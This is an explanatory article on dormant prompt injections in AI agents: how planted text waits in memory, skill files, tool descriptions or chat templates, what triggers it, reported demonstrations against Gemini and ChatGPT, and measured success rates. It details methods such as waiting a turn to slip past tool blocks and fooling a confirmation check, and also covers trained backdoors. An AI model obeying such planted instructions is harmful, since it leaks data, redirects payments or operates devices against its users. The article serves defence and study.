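# Dormant instructions in documents and AI memory: how they wait, what sets them off and how to detect them

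## What a dormant instruction is

A dormant instruction is text that someone plants where an AI system will read it, directing the system to do something once a condition is met. The condition might be a date, a phrase the user types, a kind of task, or the next time the system retrieves the text. Until then the system behaves normally. The technique is a form of prompt injection, in which an outsider's text steers a system built on a language model. In the better-known form, immediate injection, the planted text takes effect as soon as the model reads it. The delayed form has no settled name, and researchers write of explosive prompts, sleeper attacks and dormant injections.

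### How an agent reads, acts and remembers

A large language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On its own it only produces text. An agent is a model combined with software that lets it act. The software gives the model a list of tools, which are functions that do things like search a mailbox, open a file or change a database record. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the text the model has read so far, and the model continues from there. A single user request can lead to a dozen of these rounds before the agent replies.

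Everything the model works from therefore arrives as one long text, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any web page that a tool has just fetched. The model keeps nothing afterwards. If an assistant seems to remember last week's conversation, its software saved some text and gave it to the model again. Anything that carries text from one request to a later one is a persistent store. Conversation history is one such store, and MITRE's *Thread*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, notes that a chat thread can run over several sessions. Many assistants also have a memory, which MITRE's *Memory* describes as a user-specific database that lasts across chats. Some agents keep skill files, which are written procedures they reuse for a type of task, and a company may attach a search index of its own documents.

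Users add to an assistant's memory by talking to it, such as by asking it to remember a preference. Outside text that reaches the conversation can also ask it to remember things. Companies already exploit this for advertising. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons with hidden instructions to remember the company behind the button as a trusted source.

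A language model has no firm internal separation between text it should obey and text it should only read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the user's input separate from the command so that the database never executes it. A language model can't keep them separate in this way, because it predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, whoever wrote them. In his example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it, and the model may treat that line as an instruction.

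In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Bruce Schneier (2024) compares language models to the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a caller could whistle commands into it. AT&T fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Developers of language models can train a model to favour its user's instructions, or mark outside text as data, and both measures lower the risk. David C sees them as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none, and he doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

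### The parts of a dormant instruction

In an invented example, a company's accounts department uses an AI assistant that can read e-mail attachments, edit supplier records and save notes to memory. An employee asks it to summarize a supplier's price list, which arrived as a PDF. Somebody has added an instruction to the PDF to replace the supplier's bank details the next time anyone approves one of its invoices. The assistant writes an accurate summary and saves a note about the supplier that includes the planted instruction. Nine days later, another employee approves an invoice from the supplier. The assistant retrieves its note and changes the bank details, and the payment goes to a stranger's account.

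The PDF is the carrier, an otherwise ordinary file that holds the planted text. The condition is the clause that ties the action to a future event, and the trigger is that event, here the approval of an invoice. The payload is the action the attacker wants, here the change of bank details. Planting happens on the day the text enters the assistant's memory, and activation happens nine days later. The attacker never needs access to the company's systems, only a reasonable guess about what the staff will eventually ask the assistant to do.

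Suppose instead that the passage only stated, falsely, that the supplier had moved to a new bank and now used a certain account. It would have no condition and no payload, yet the assistant could save the account number and use it for the next payment. This is a corrupted fact, and researchers disagree about whether it counts as a dormant instruction.

### Three definitions

The broadest definition comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*. They divide an agent's working life into interactions, each of which is a complete run that begins with a user's query $x_t$. The persistent state at that point, meaning whatever the agent has kept from earlier runs, is $s_t$. The record of the interaction, $h_t$, consists of the query, the state and the sequence of tool calls and results. When the interaction ends, the software updates the state:

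$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, h_t)$

A safety indicator $U(h_t)$ equals 1 if the attacker reaches the objective during interaction $t$ and 0 otherwise. In what Li and colleagues call a sleeper attack, hostile text enters through a tool result in interaction $t$ and survives into $s_{t+1}$, while the objective stays unmet:

$U(h_t) = 0$

Then, $k$ interactions later, the agent answers a new query with the contaminated state in front of it, and the attack succeeds:

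$U(h_{t+k}) = 1$

In the supplier example, $t$ is the request for a summary and $t+k$ is the approval of the invoice. The contamination reaches the later interaction only through what the agent has kept. The query $x_{t+k}$ and every tool result that follows it can be ordinary.

Under these equations, the planted text needs no condition, trigger phrase or instruction. Li and colleagues therefore count corrupted facts as one of their three attack strategies. The other two are the plain dormant instruction and a variant in which the agent asks the user for a missing detail, then uses the answer to carry out the payload. Even an injection meant to work immediately would qualify if it failed on the first reading, stayed in memory and worked a week later.

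*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes an explosive prompt as a combination of a condition word such as "if" or "when", a trigger, a payload and, optionally, a jailbreak, which is wording meant to persuade the model to comply. When the agent first reads the text, it must carry out the original request as normal, and when the trigger arrives, it must make the payload's tool calls. In the paper's running example, the agent summarises some e-mail, the user replies "thanks", and the agent forwards the mailbox to the attacker.

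They stress that a single retrieved document is enough and that the attack needs no persistent store. This difference is partly one of vocabulary, because the document is still in the conversation when the user says thanks, and Li and colleagues treat conversation history as persistent state. Excluding corrupted facts is a substantive difference, since a false statement alone has neither a condition nor a payload. The formula from Szczepaniak and colleagues is also narrower than their description, because it places the trigger inside the user's later message, while the triggers they describe include dates, the user's job title and the arrival of sensitive data. The supplier's PDF fits their description, but it fits the formula only if the employee's message refers to the approval.

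MITRE, an American research organisation, lists the technique as AML.T0094 in its catalogue of attacks, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems (*ATLAS*, 2026). MITRE's *Delay Execution of LLM Instructions* defines it as including instructions for the system to follow on a future event, such as a keyword or the next interaction, in order to evade detection or bypass controls. One such control blocks certain tools during any conversation turn with untrusted text in context. An instruction that waits for the following turn can bypass this control, as a 2024 demonstration against Google's Gemini showed, according to *Delay Execution of LLM Instructions* in PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the catalogue.

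The ATLAS entry covers only instructions, so it excludes corrupted facts. It doesn't specify where the text waits or what counts as success. It is easy to confuse with a neighbouring MITRE entry, *Triggered* (AML.T0051.002), which covers injections set off by a user's action or an event in the victim's environment, whether or not the text itself defers the action.

The definition matters to buyers and auditors because a scanner that looks for conditional wording may do well against explosive prompts and still miss every corrupted fact that Li and colleagues would count as an attack. A vendor's claim to "detect delayed injection" means little unless the vendor states whether the product looks for conditional wording, corrupted facts or both.

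### Logic bombs and trained backdoors

The logic bomb, a relative of the dormant instruction, has existed in software for decades. MITRE's *Logic/Time Bomb* defines it as code designed to disrupt a product's legitimate operation after a certain time or when a logical condition holds. The computer evaluates that condition exactly, and an analyst who has the code can look for the comparison with a date and read what comes after it. A dormant instruction has no such line to look for, because an attacker can phrase the same condition in any number of ways. The model also has to infer from context whether the trigger has occurred, and it can be wrong. Szczepaniak and colleagues found that with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, fewer than half of the successful attacks had stayed fully dormant until the trigger occurred.

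MITRE's *Delay Execution* describes malware that sleeps, or repeats pointless commands, until the time limit of an automated analysis has passed. A dormant instruction can likewise escape a test that shows a document to an isolated agent once and then stops.

A trained backdoor behaves much like a dormant instruction, but it is stored in the model itself rather than in a document or memory. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that the attacker tampers with the training data or procedure so that the finished model behaves normally on clean input but produces the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines one such model, which repeats a single hateful sentence whenever a prompt opens with a fixed marker for deployment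 and otherwise acts as a helpful assistant.

That rule sits in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, so deleting documents doesn't remove it. A dormant instruction sits in text, so a defender can remove it by finding and deleting every copy. An attacker can also use it unchanged against models from different vendors, though some are far more susceptible than others. Szczepaniak and colleagues call the explosive prompt a backdoor without training-time access. The terms are easy to confuse because the *Sleeper Agents* experiments of 2024 were about trained backdoors, while the sleeper attack of Li and colleagues uses stored text.

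### Why a harmless first reading proves little

A tester can check for an immediate injection by giving the document to an isolated agent and watching what the agent does. This test can reveal a dormant instruction only if the tester supplies the trigger, which the attacker chose and the tester does not know. Without the trigger, the run is uneventful, as the attacker intends and the definition requires ($U(h_t) = 0$). The agent would summarize the supplier's PDF accurately even if the tester ran it a hundred times.

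A dormant instruction is no easier to detect when the later request arrives. Li and colleagues point out that the triggering request can be unrelated to the one that brought the text in, and that everything the agent fetches while handling it can be harmless. If an employee approves a genuine invoice, a filter that examines only that day's message and tool results will find nothing odd, because the planted passage comes from the assistant's own notes.

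The harm can also be hard to trace back to its source. In Fraunhofer IIS's *The Hidden Threat of Dormant Injections in Long-Term LLM Agents*, Ching-Yu Kao reports experiments with agents that handle financial tasks. Defences that worked against immediate injection often detected dormant injections only after the agent had taken the risky action, and in many cases nobody could reliably trace the source. These results are preliminary, and Kao gives no figures.

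A defender can still look for a dormant instruction in several ways. An ingestion scan checks the document before the model reads it or a store saves it. A write check examines what the agent is about to save, and an action check examines a tool call just before the software carries it out. Trigger simulation runs the document through an isolated agent while supplying likely triggers. The ingestion scan has a clear advantage because the condition and payload are together in one passage when the supplier's PDF arrives. By the day of the approval, the assistant may have summarised or reworded that passage.

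### Recall, false-positive rate, AUC and attack success rate

Studies of these defences rely on four measures, illustrated below with invented counts. In the example, an ingestion scan examines 100 planted documents and 1,000 harmless ones. Testers then give the agent each planted document together with its trigger, once with the scan off and once with it on.

| | Documents | Flagged | Let through | Payloads that fire, scan off | Payloads that fire, scan on |
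|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 100 | 80 | 20 | 30 | 12 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | – | – |

Recall is the share of planted documents that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it flags, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Both depend on a threshold, because a typical detector gives each document a score and flags those that score above the threshold. Lowering it catches more planted documents but also flags more harmless ones.

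AUC, short for "area under the curve", doesn't depend on any single threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a random planted document scores higher than a random harmless one. The documents in the table form 100,000 such pairs, and if the planted document scored higher in 96,000 of them, the AUC would be 0.96. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A detector with a high AUC can still miss most planted documents if its operator sets the threshold too high.

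The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the payload's action. In the table, it is 30% with the scan off and 12% with it on. The scan caught four-fifths of the planted documents but stopped only three-fifths of the attacks that would have worked, because the 20 documents it missed included a large share of the effective ones. Szczepaniak and colleagues saw a real case of this mismatch when the detector with the lower recall let slightly fewer attacks succeed.

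The definition of success varies between studies. Szczepaniak and colleagues require the payload's tool call to run against a working test environment. Li and colleagues use fixed rules to check whether the right calls occurred in the right order and with the right values, such as the attacker's address. They calculate the success rate over all runs, including those in which the agent never saved the planted text, so a low rate can mean that the agent ignored the payload or that the text never reached the store.

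## Listing where planted text can wait and what can set it off

To find dormant instructions, a defender needs to list the places where text can outlast a single request and the events that could make that text take effect. Most assistants have several of each. In the running example, the place was the assistant's memory, which stored the instruction from the supplier's PDF, and the event was the approval of an invoice.

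### Where planted text can wait

| Store | Who can write to it | How long text survives | How it returns to the model | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The user, the model and any tool that fetches outside text | Until the chat ends or someone deletes it | The software resends it with every message | The user, though the chat window may not show raw tool results |
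| Long-term memory | The model, on request or automatically | Until someone deletes or overwrites the entry | In every new chat, or when a search finds it | The user or an administrator, if the product lists its memories |
| Skill and rule files | The agent, its owner and the authors of shared skills | Until someone edits the file | When a task matches the skill, or on a schedule | Anyone with access to the files |
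| Retrieval index | Anyone whose documents the index covers | Until someone removes the document and updates the index | When a question resembles the passage | The index's administrator |
| Tool descriptions | The operator of the tool | While the tool stays connected | When the agent loads its list of tools | The user, in an approval window that may be incomplete |
| Chat template | Whoever packaged the model file | As long as the file is in use | On every call to the model | Anyone who has the file |

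Conversation history is the easiest store for an outsider to reach, because whatever a tool fetches goes straight into it. *Logic layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (2025) lists the replay of stored messages across sessions without proper validation among the weaknesses behind delayed attacks. Starting a new chat clears this store but not the others. Li and colleagues examined failed attacks in which the planted text had still reached memory or a skill. When they tried the trigger again in a new session, some of those attacks succeeded.

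Memory is harder to reach, but many agents save to it without being asked. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an office assistant that turns each e-mail its user receives into a memory. Depending on the design, it saves a summary, a list of facts, a record of steps that worked or the whole text. An outsider can write to such a memory by sending an e-mail, as in the attack that Torres and colleagues call GhostWriter. They count the planting as successful only if the payload survives the conversion into a memory.

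According to *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), planted text survives conversion into memory less easily than most earlier studies assumed. Memory software often picks out the statements that look worth keeping, rewrites them and files unrelated statements separately. This can separate a trigger from its payload or remove the trigger altogether. The paper's attack, also called MemPoison, ties the two together in one statement that the software tends to keep whole. Because the software rewrites what it stores, a defender who searches memory for the original document's wording may find nothing even when the instruction is there.

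Some memories also store text from more than one person. Wang and colleagues point to team assistants in workplace chat programs, where one agent serves a channel and builds a shared memory from everyone's messages. Any member of the channel, or anyone who has broken into a member's account, can influence what the agent does for the others.

A single skill file can affect many tasks. Li and colleagues' test system has 21 skills for broad categories of work and 309 for individual tools, and the agent can update both levels as it works. An instruction planted in a category-level skill could reach the agent during any task in that category. Li and colleagues also suggest that skills may be harder to inspect than memory or conversation history, because they can hold more abstract information. Text planted in a rule file, which contains standing instructions, can reach the agent even more often.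 *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a checklist file in the agent software OpenClaw that the agent reads every 30 minutes by default, even when no user is present.

### Tool descriptions and chat templates

Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that appeared in late 2024. *MCP-ITP* (2026) explains that each tool has a description in ordinary language, which enters the model's context when the user registers the tool. According to *MCPTox* (2025), the agent treats the whole description as a true account of what the tool does. A tool's operator can therefore plant a standing instruction in the description, including one about a different tool that takes effect when the agent calls that other tool. *MCPXKIT* (2025) describes cases in which nobody calls the malicious tool, but its description changes how the agent uses a harmless one.

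A user who approves a tool may not see everything in its description. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists instructions written in characters that a model can read but a person can't see on screen. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports that, across three independent server implementations, the model received text that the approval window didn't show. *ETDI* (2025) found that the protocol had no built-in way to verify a tool's origin, so an impostor could copy a trusted tool's name and description.

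A tool's operator can change it after users have come to trust it, which *MCPThreatHive* (2026) lists as a "rug pull". The delay comes from the operator, not from any condition in the text. Even inspecting the full description at approval can't reveal the harmful version, because it doesn't exist yet. A defender has to keep a copy of the approved description and compare it with the current one.

However, MCPTox found that injections written for documents worked much less often in tool descriptions.

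A chat template is a small program that comes with a downloadable model and converts a conversation into the format the model learned in training. Most users of such models run compressed copies instead of the developer's original release. Volunteers package each copy with a template in a single file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a malicious packager can add a condition to the template in fewer than ten lines. When the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase, the template inserts an instruction at the start of the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. For any other message, it produces the same output as the original template.

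This store is closer to a logic bomb than the others because ordinary code checks for the phrase, so the model doesn't have to infer anything. The instruction also never passes through a filter on documents or user messages. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a simpler version that adds the instruction to the system prompt. If the template adds it on every call, the model has to determine whether the trigger has occurred.

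Fogel and colleagues uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and its security scans did not flag them. Those scans look for malware and unsafe code, and the template contained only standard programming constructs. A defender can compare a template with the one the model's developer published. Organisations often edit templates for good reasons, though, so a difference shows what to inspect but doesn't prove tampering. A company that rents its model from a vendor never handles the template, so it has to rely on the vendor for this check.

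### Phrases, tasks and identity

*Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) writes a trigger as a function of the agent's memory $\mathcal{M}_i$, its surroundings $\mathcal{E}$ and the time $\mathcal{T}$:

$\tau(\mathcal{M}_i, \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{T}) \in \{0, 1\}$

A value of 1 means the condition holds. A malicious chat template can compute such a function directly. With text in any other store, the model has to infer whether the condition holds from what it reads, so the trigger can fire only if some evidence of the condition reaches the context. The evidence needed differs by type of trigger, and a defender can use it to determine which triggers are possible in a given system.

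Phrases need the least setup, since the user supplies them. Attackers choose phrases that users are almost certain to say, such as "thanks" at the end of a conversation. Szczepaniak and colleagues found these closing remarks more effective than the other two families of trigger they tested, and they point out that users are paying little attention by then. The carrier can also prompt the phrase, for example by making the assistant end its answer with a question most people would answer yes to.

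Tasks and tool calls are equally easy for a model to recognise, because the request names them. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) plants rules in an agent's memory that apply whenever the user makes a harmless, routine request. One rule copies e-mail content to another account when the user sends a message, and another adds an outsider to the guest list when the user creates a calendar event. A trigger can also combine conditions. Li and colleagues tried triggers that required two harmless cues in the same request.

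An identity trigger restricts the payload to certain people, companies or kinds of application. Szczepaniak and colleagues give the examples of a chief executive, a named company and a coding assistant. The trigger works only if the context reveals who the user is, perhaps through a job title in the system prompt or an e-mail signature. A tester who opens the document under an ordinary account would not set it off. Szczepaniak and colleagues did not test identity triggers, so their results don't measure how well such targeting works.

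### What a date trigger needs

A language model has no clock and does nothing between requests. A date trigger therefore works only if the surrounding software puts the current date in the model's context and starts the agent on or after the trigger date.

An agent can learn the date from the system prompt, a tool that returns the time or a calendar it reads. Without any of these, it cannot reliably tell that the date set in a planted instruction has arrived. An agent often starts only when a user asks it something, so an instruction set for 1 November might not fire until 3 November, when someone next uses the agent and the planted text returns to the context.

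A scheduler can set off planted text without a user prompting the agent. *Agents of Chaos* describes two kinds of scheduling in OpenClaw. Heartbeats start the agent at regular intervals in the main session, where it reads its checklist and reports anything that needs attention. Cron jobs run at set times or after a set delay, and they can run in a separate session without the main conversation's history. In a separate session, the model would not read text planted in the main conversation, but it would read any text planted in the job's own instructions every time the job ran.

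Starting the agent doesn't guarantee that it will notice the date. *PM-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents remember to carry out ordinary tasks later, and some of its cues stay hidden until the agent asks for them. A heartbeat every 30 or 60 simulated minutes reminds the agent to check but doesn't reveal the cue. An attacker's instruction has the same problem if the agent has to look up the date.

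There is little direct evidence on date triggers. Szczepaniak and colleagues mention them without testing them. Li and colleagues report results for "time" triggers, but their example is a user saying that an answer is needed before a 5 p.m. deadline, a phrase that would work on any day. An attacker can also avoid relying on a date trigger by having the assistant create a scheduled task at once. The product's own scheduler then runs the task on the set date, so scheduled tasks belong on the defender's list of stores.

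### When a matching question is the trigger

A large memory or document collection won't fit in the model's context, so the software fetches only the passages that seem relevant. It usually does this with embeddings. An embedding model converts a piece of text into a list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The software stores a vector for every passage. When a question arrives, it computes the question's vector $q$ and compares it with each passage's vector $p$, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

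$\cos(q, p) = \dfrac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert}$

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a question about paying the supplier has the vector (4, 3), a planted note about the supplier's bank details has (3, 4), and a note about the office party has (3, −4). Each vector has length 5. The planted note scores (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and the party note scores (12 − 12)/25 = 0. The software puts the highest-scoring passages into the context, so it fetches the planted note.

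Any question close enough to the planted note's subject will bring it back, so the attacker doesn't need a trigger phrase. In the GhostWriter example, an e-mail gives a false new address for a colleague, and the agent saves it. When the user later asks the agent to write to that colleague, it retrieves the false address and sends the message there. The address is a corrupted fact, almost the same as the false bank account in the supplier example. An attacker who can guess how people phrase their requests can also write the planted text to resemble those requests.

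MemPoison uses retrieval more selectively, bringing the poisoned memory into the context only when a query contains its trigger. Ordinary use is therefore unlikely to expose it. Wang and colleagues note that the user doesn't have to type the trigger. An attacker can put it in a web page or shared document that the user later asks the agent to read.

A conditional instruction in a searchable memory takes effect only if the software retrieves it and the model then treats its condition as met. For example, an instruction to act when someone approves an invoice does nothing if the approval request doesn't cause the software to retrieve it. Products that load all their memories into every chat don't need this retrieval step.

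### Five demonstrations against products

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers used several of these stores and triggers against products from Google and OpenAI. They showed that the attacks were possible, though not how often they would succeed.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger published the earliest of the five in 2024, in a post titled *Google Gemini* on his blog, Embrace The Red. He noticed that Gemini would search for flights or hotels while handling untrusted text, but would not open the user's e-mail or documents in the same turn. He sent an e-mail containing an instruction for Gemini to follow at the user's next request. The instruction waited in the conversation history, and any new request could trigger it. When the user sent another message after Gemini had read the e-mail, Gemini searched the user's online files for a document about cats and displayed its text. Google confirmed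 that it was tracking the issue but didn't tell him how it would respond. The immediate risk was limited because Google had already closed a known route for sending such data to an attacker.

Rehberger next targeted ChatGPT's long-term memory, which OpenAI had introduced in February 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). In Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, he describes a web page that made ChatGPT save an instruction to send the user's messages and its own replies to an attacker's server. ChatGPT included the saved instruction in every new conversation, so starting a chat was enough to trigger it. OpenAI closed his first report on false memories, from May 2024, as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. After he demonstrated the data theft in June, OpenAI blocked that route in the macOS app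 in September, but a web page or document could still write to the memory.

In February 2025 he combined the two methods against Gemini's memory. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes a document that made Gemini add a conditional instruction to its summary and end with a friendly question. The instruction stayed in the conversation history until the user gave a reply such as "yes" or "no". Gemini then saved false details about the user to long-term memory, where they could affect later sessions. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low but left open the possibility of a fix. Gemini shows a notice when it saves a memory, so an attentive user could have caught the false entry.

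In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (August 2025) extended the technique to actions in the user's home. They put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, the title entered the conversation, and a later "thanks" or similar word set off the instructions. Gemini deleted calendar events, turned on a boiler, opened windows and joined a video call that streamed from the user's phone. Google's design allowed only a central model, not the calendar component, to start the component that controls the home. The attack got around this restriction because the calendar component passed the planted title to the central model as part of its ordinary answer.

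Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. They scored likelihood by how easily someone could mount an attack, not by how often attacks happen. Google called the techniques theoretical, even though the researchers had run them against the live product on their own accounts. The company added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for injections.

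SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (June 2026) tested those defences through Gemini's voice assistant. The planted text arrived in a message notification, which the assistant reads aloud on request, and then waited in the conversation history. The older delayed instructions now failed every time. The SafeBreach researcher inferred that Google's check compared the user's reply with the assistant's last message to see whether a "yes" made sense as permission. The new attack made the assistant include in that message a request for permission that the check could read but the user would not notice or understand. The user then said "yes" to something else.

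With this method, Gemini opened windows and started a video stream. It also saved a false name to long-term memory and created a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 p.m. The team had failed to achieve either of these lasting effects in the 2025 work. SafeBreach reported the flaws to Google in August 2025, and in November Google confirmed that changes to its content classifier had stopped the attacks.

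### Why the block lapses on the next turn

Four of the five demonstrations exploit the same gap in the control that blocks sensitive tools. The control applies only during the turn in which untrusted text arrives, but that text stays in the conversation history afterwards. When the user sends a new message without outside text, the block no longer applies. The model reads the harmless message together with the planted instruction and makes a tool call that the user's own words seem to authorise. The ChatGPT memory attack didn't need this gap because a web page could trigger the memory tool immediately.

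The same thing can happen in a model trained to ignore instructions in outside data. In tests by Szczepaniak and colleagues, one such model, Meta-SecAlign-70B, resisted the immediate injections, but some delayed ones succeeded. These all took effect on the trigger turn, when the planted text was part of the trusted conversation history.

Rehberger recommended requiring the user's confirmation for every sensitive tool call once untrusted text has entered a chat. The SafeBreach work shows that a "yes" in the conversation is unreliable proof of consent, because an attacker who controls part of the conversation can change what the "yes" appears to answer.

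### The inventory for the supplier example

Suppose the accounts department's assistant has a memory that all the employees share. It also follows a written invoice procedure, searches an index of supplier documents, can schedule tasks and reaches the supplier database through an outside firm's MCP tool. The department rents the assistant's model from a vendor.

| Where text could wait | Who could write there | What would bring it back | Who can check it |
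|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox with the original PDF | Anyone who e-mails the department | A request to read the PDF again | Employees with access to the mailbox |
| Chat that produced the summary | The assistant, by reading the PDF | The same employee's next message | That employee |
| Shared memory | The assistant, from any employee's chat | A request that resembles the note | The assistant's administrator |
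| Invoice procedure | Finance staff, and the assistant if it may edit the file | An invoice approval | Finance staff |
| Index of supplier documents | Anyone whose attachments staff add to it | A question about the supplier | The index's administrator |
| Description of the database tool | The outside firm | Any request while the tool is connected | An administrator who reads the raw description |
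| Scheduled tasks | Employees and the assistant | The set time | Whoever can list the tasks |
| Chat template | The model vendor | Every call to the model | The vendor |

The trigger in the example is a task, and it works only if the approval request causes the assistant to retrieve the saved note. The same PDF could instead have named a phrase, such as "thanks", a person, such as the finance director, or the date of the monthly payment run. The date would work only if the assistant could see it and a person or scheduled task started the assistant that day.

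The employee approved the invoice in a different chat from the one that produced the summary, so the first chat could not have passed on the instruction. The shared memory could have, so the defender should look there first. But the PDF is still in the mailbox, and the assistant may save the instruction again if an employee asks for another summary.

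## Measuring how often planted instructions fire

The demonstrations against Gemini and ChatGPT showed that delayed attacks can work. To judge whether a particular assistant is exposed, a tester also needs to know how often these attacks work and what affects the rate. Three studies from 2026 show how to test this. Szczepaniak and colleagues compared dormant instructions with immediate ones hidden in the same documents. Li and colleagues compared the stores where planted text can lie dormant. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues followed false memories from the moment an assistant saves them to the moment it acts on them.

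### Dormant and immediate versions of the same attack

A success rate for dormant instructions means little by itself, because the model might have obeyed the same instruction without a trigger. Szczepaniak and colleagues therefore wrote two versions of every attack, with the same payload, carrier and tools. The immediate version stated the payload as an order, and the dormant version tied it to something the user would say later. They ran 896 pairs on each of seven models.

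The runs took place in AgentDojo, a public test environment whose agents have working tools for an office mailbox and calendar, a bank, a Slack workspace and a travel service. Each run lasted two turns. In the first, the agent read the planted document while doing an ordinary job, such as summarising e-mail. In the second, the user supplied the trigger. Runs with the immediate version had the same second turn, so the dormant version had no extra chance to succeed.

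Szczepaniak and colleagues counted a run as a success only if the payload's tool call went through. For a payload meant to steal money, this meant a transfer or a scheduled payment in the test bank. They also recorded whether anything in the environment had changed, which is a looser measure because harmless calls change things too. On Llama-3.1-70B, the looser measure gave a rate of 32.3%, compared with 26.1% for the strict one.

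| Model | Immediate version (%) | Dormant version (%) | Dormant, fired on first reading (%) | Dormant, fired on the trigger turn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 0.0 | 34.2 | 0.3 | 33.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.1 | 26.1 | 0.0 | 26.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 3.0 | 19.4 | 2.6 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 13.1 | 0.2 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
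| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Mean | 2.4 | 16.5 | 1.9 | 15.3 |

The dormant version worked more often on every model. Because the attacks came in pairs, Szczepaniak and colleagues could use McNemar's test, which excludes pairs with the same outcome and checks whether the rest favor one version. On Grok-4.20, the outcomes differed in about 306 pairs, and the dormant version was the one that worked in all of them. Even the two-point difference on the Qwen models was larger than chance would explain.

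The last two columns are a control for when instructions fire. Without it, a tester could mistake a badly timed immediate attack for a dormant one. No immediate instruction fired on the second turn in any model, so the extra turn did not raise their firing rate. Of the dormant instructions that fired, most did so only on the second turn. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where many fired on the first turn and some fired on both. In only 8.4% of its runs did the instruction fire on the second turn but not the first. Counting only such runs lowers the mean for all seven models from 16.5% to between 14% and 15%.

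A model's resistance to immediate instructions is a poor predictor of its resistance to dormant ones, so a tester has to measure both. Szczepaniak and colleagues conclude that the models that best resist immediate instructions are the most susceptible to dormant ones, but their table only partly supports this. Five models carried out at most 0.1% of the immediate instructions, and their rates for dormant instructions ranged from 2.1% to 34.2%.

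The gap also depends on the set-up. To test defences, Szczepaniak and colleagues ran a larger set of 2,002 pairs on another model, Llama-3.3-70B. With no defence, the model carried out 18.7% of the immediate instructions and about 27% of the dormant ones, and 12.0% of the dormant ones fired on first reading. Delay still helped the attacker, but the gap was much smaller than the sevenfold difference between 16.5% and 2.4%.

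### Which triggers and payloads worked

Closing remarks such as "thanks" and "bye" were the most effective of the three families of trigger, with an average success rate of 26.7% over the seven models. Verbs that ask the agent to do something averaged 11.2%, and the third family, called "meta references" in the paper, averaged 2.2%. The families ranked in this order on every model except Qwen2.5-72B, where all the rates were below 3%. On Grok-4.20, the rate for closing remarks reached 59.6%.

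One possible reason is that a user who says "thanks" has asked for nothing else, so the agent has no competing task. Szczepaniak and colleagues suggest more broadly that delay works because a dormant instruction adds to the user's request instead of overriding it. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate these effects from those of other differences between the phrasings.

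Success rates depended on the payload as much as on the trigger. Llama-3.1-70B added an outsider to a Slack workspace or channel in 75% of the relevant runs, but it never deleted a file or e-mail for the attacker and never made an unwanted travel booking. Grok-4.20 made the unwanted bookings in 64% of runs. Attacks in the financial fraud group, the most relevant to the accounts department in the supplier example, had success rates ranging from 0% on both Qwen models to 42% on Llama-3.1-70B.

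An overall firing rate is an average over the mix of payloads the testers chose. An assistant that can send money but can't book hotels therefore needs a test built from its own tools.

### Thirty trials on each of nine products

Products add confirmations, filters and standing instructions that models in a test environment lack, so Szczepaniak and colleagues also tested nine products in August 2026. Eight were coding agents, including OpenAI Codex, Gemini CLI, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, and the ninth was Google Assistant. The researchers ran 30 dormant attacks and 30 immediate ones against each product.

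For the coding agents, the researchers placed the text in the README file of a repository they controlled. A user asked the agent to download and read the files, then sent a harmless follow-up containing the trigger. The attack counted as a success if a planted secret reached the researchers' server. For Google Assistant, they looked for actions such as operating devices in the home or deleting calendar events.

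The dormant version succeeded in 43% to 83% of trials, depending on the product. The immediate version succeeded in only one trial, on Gemini CLI.
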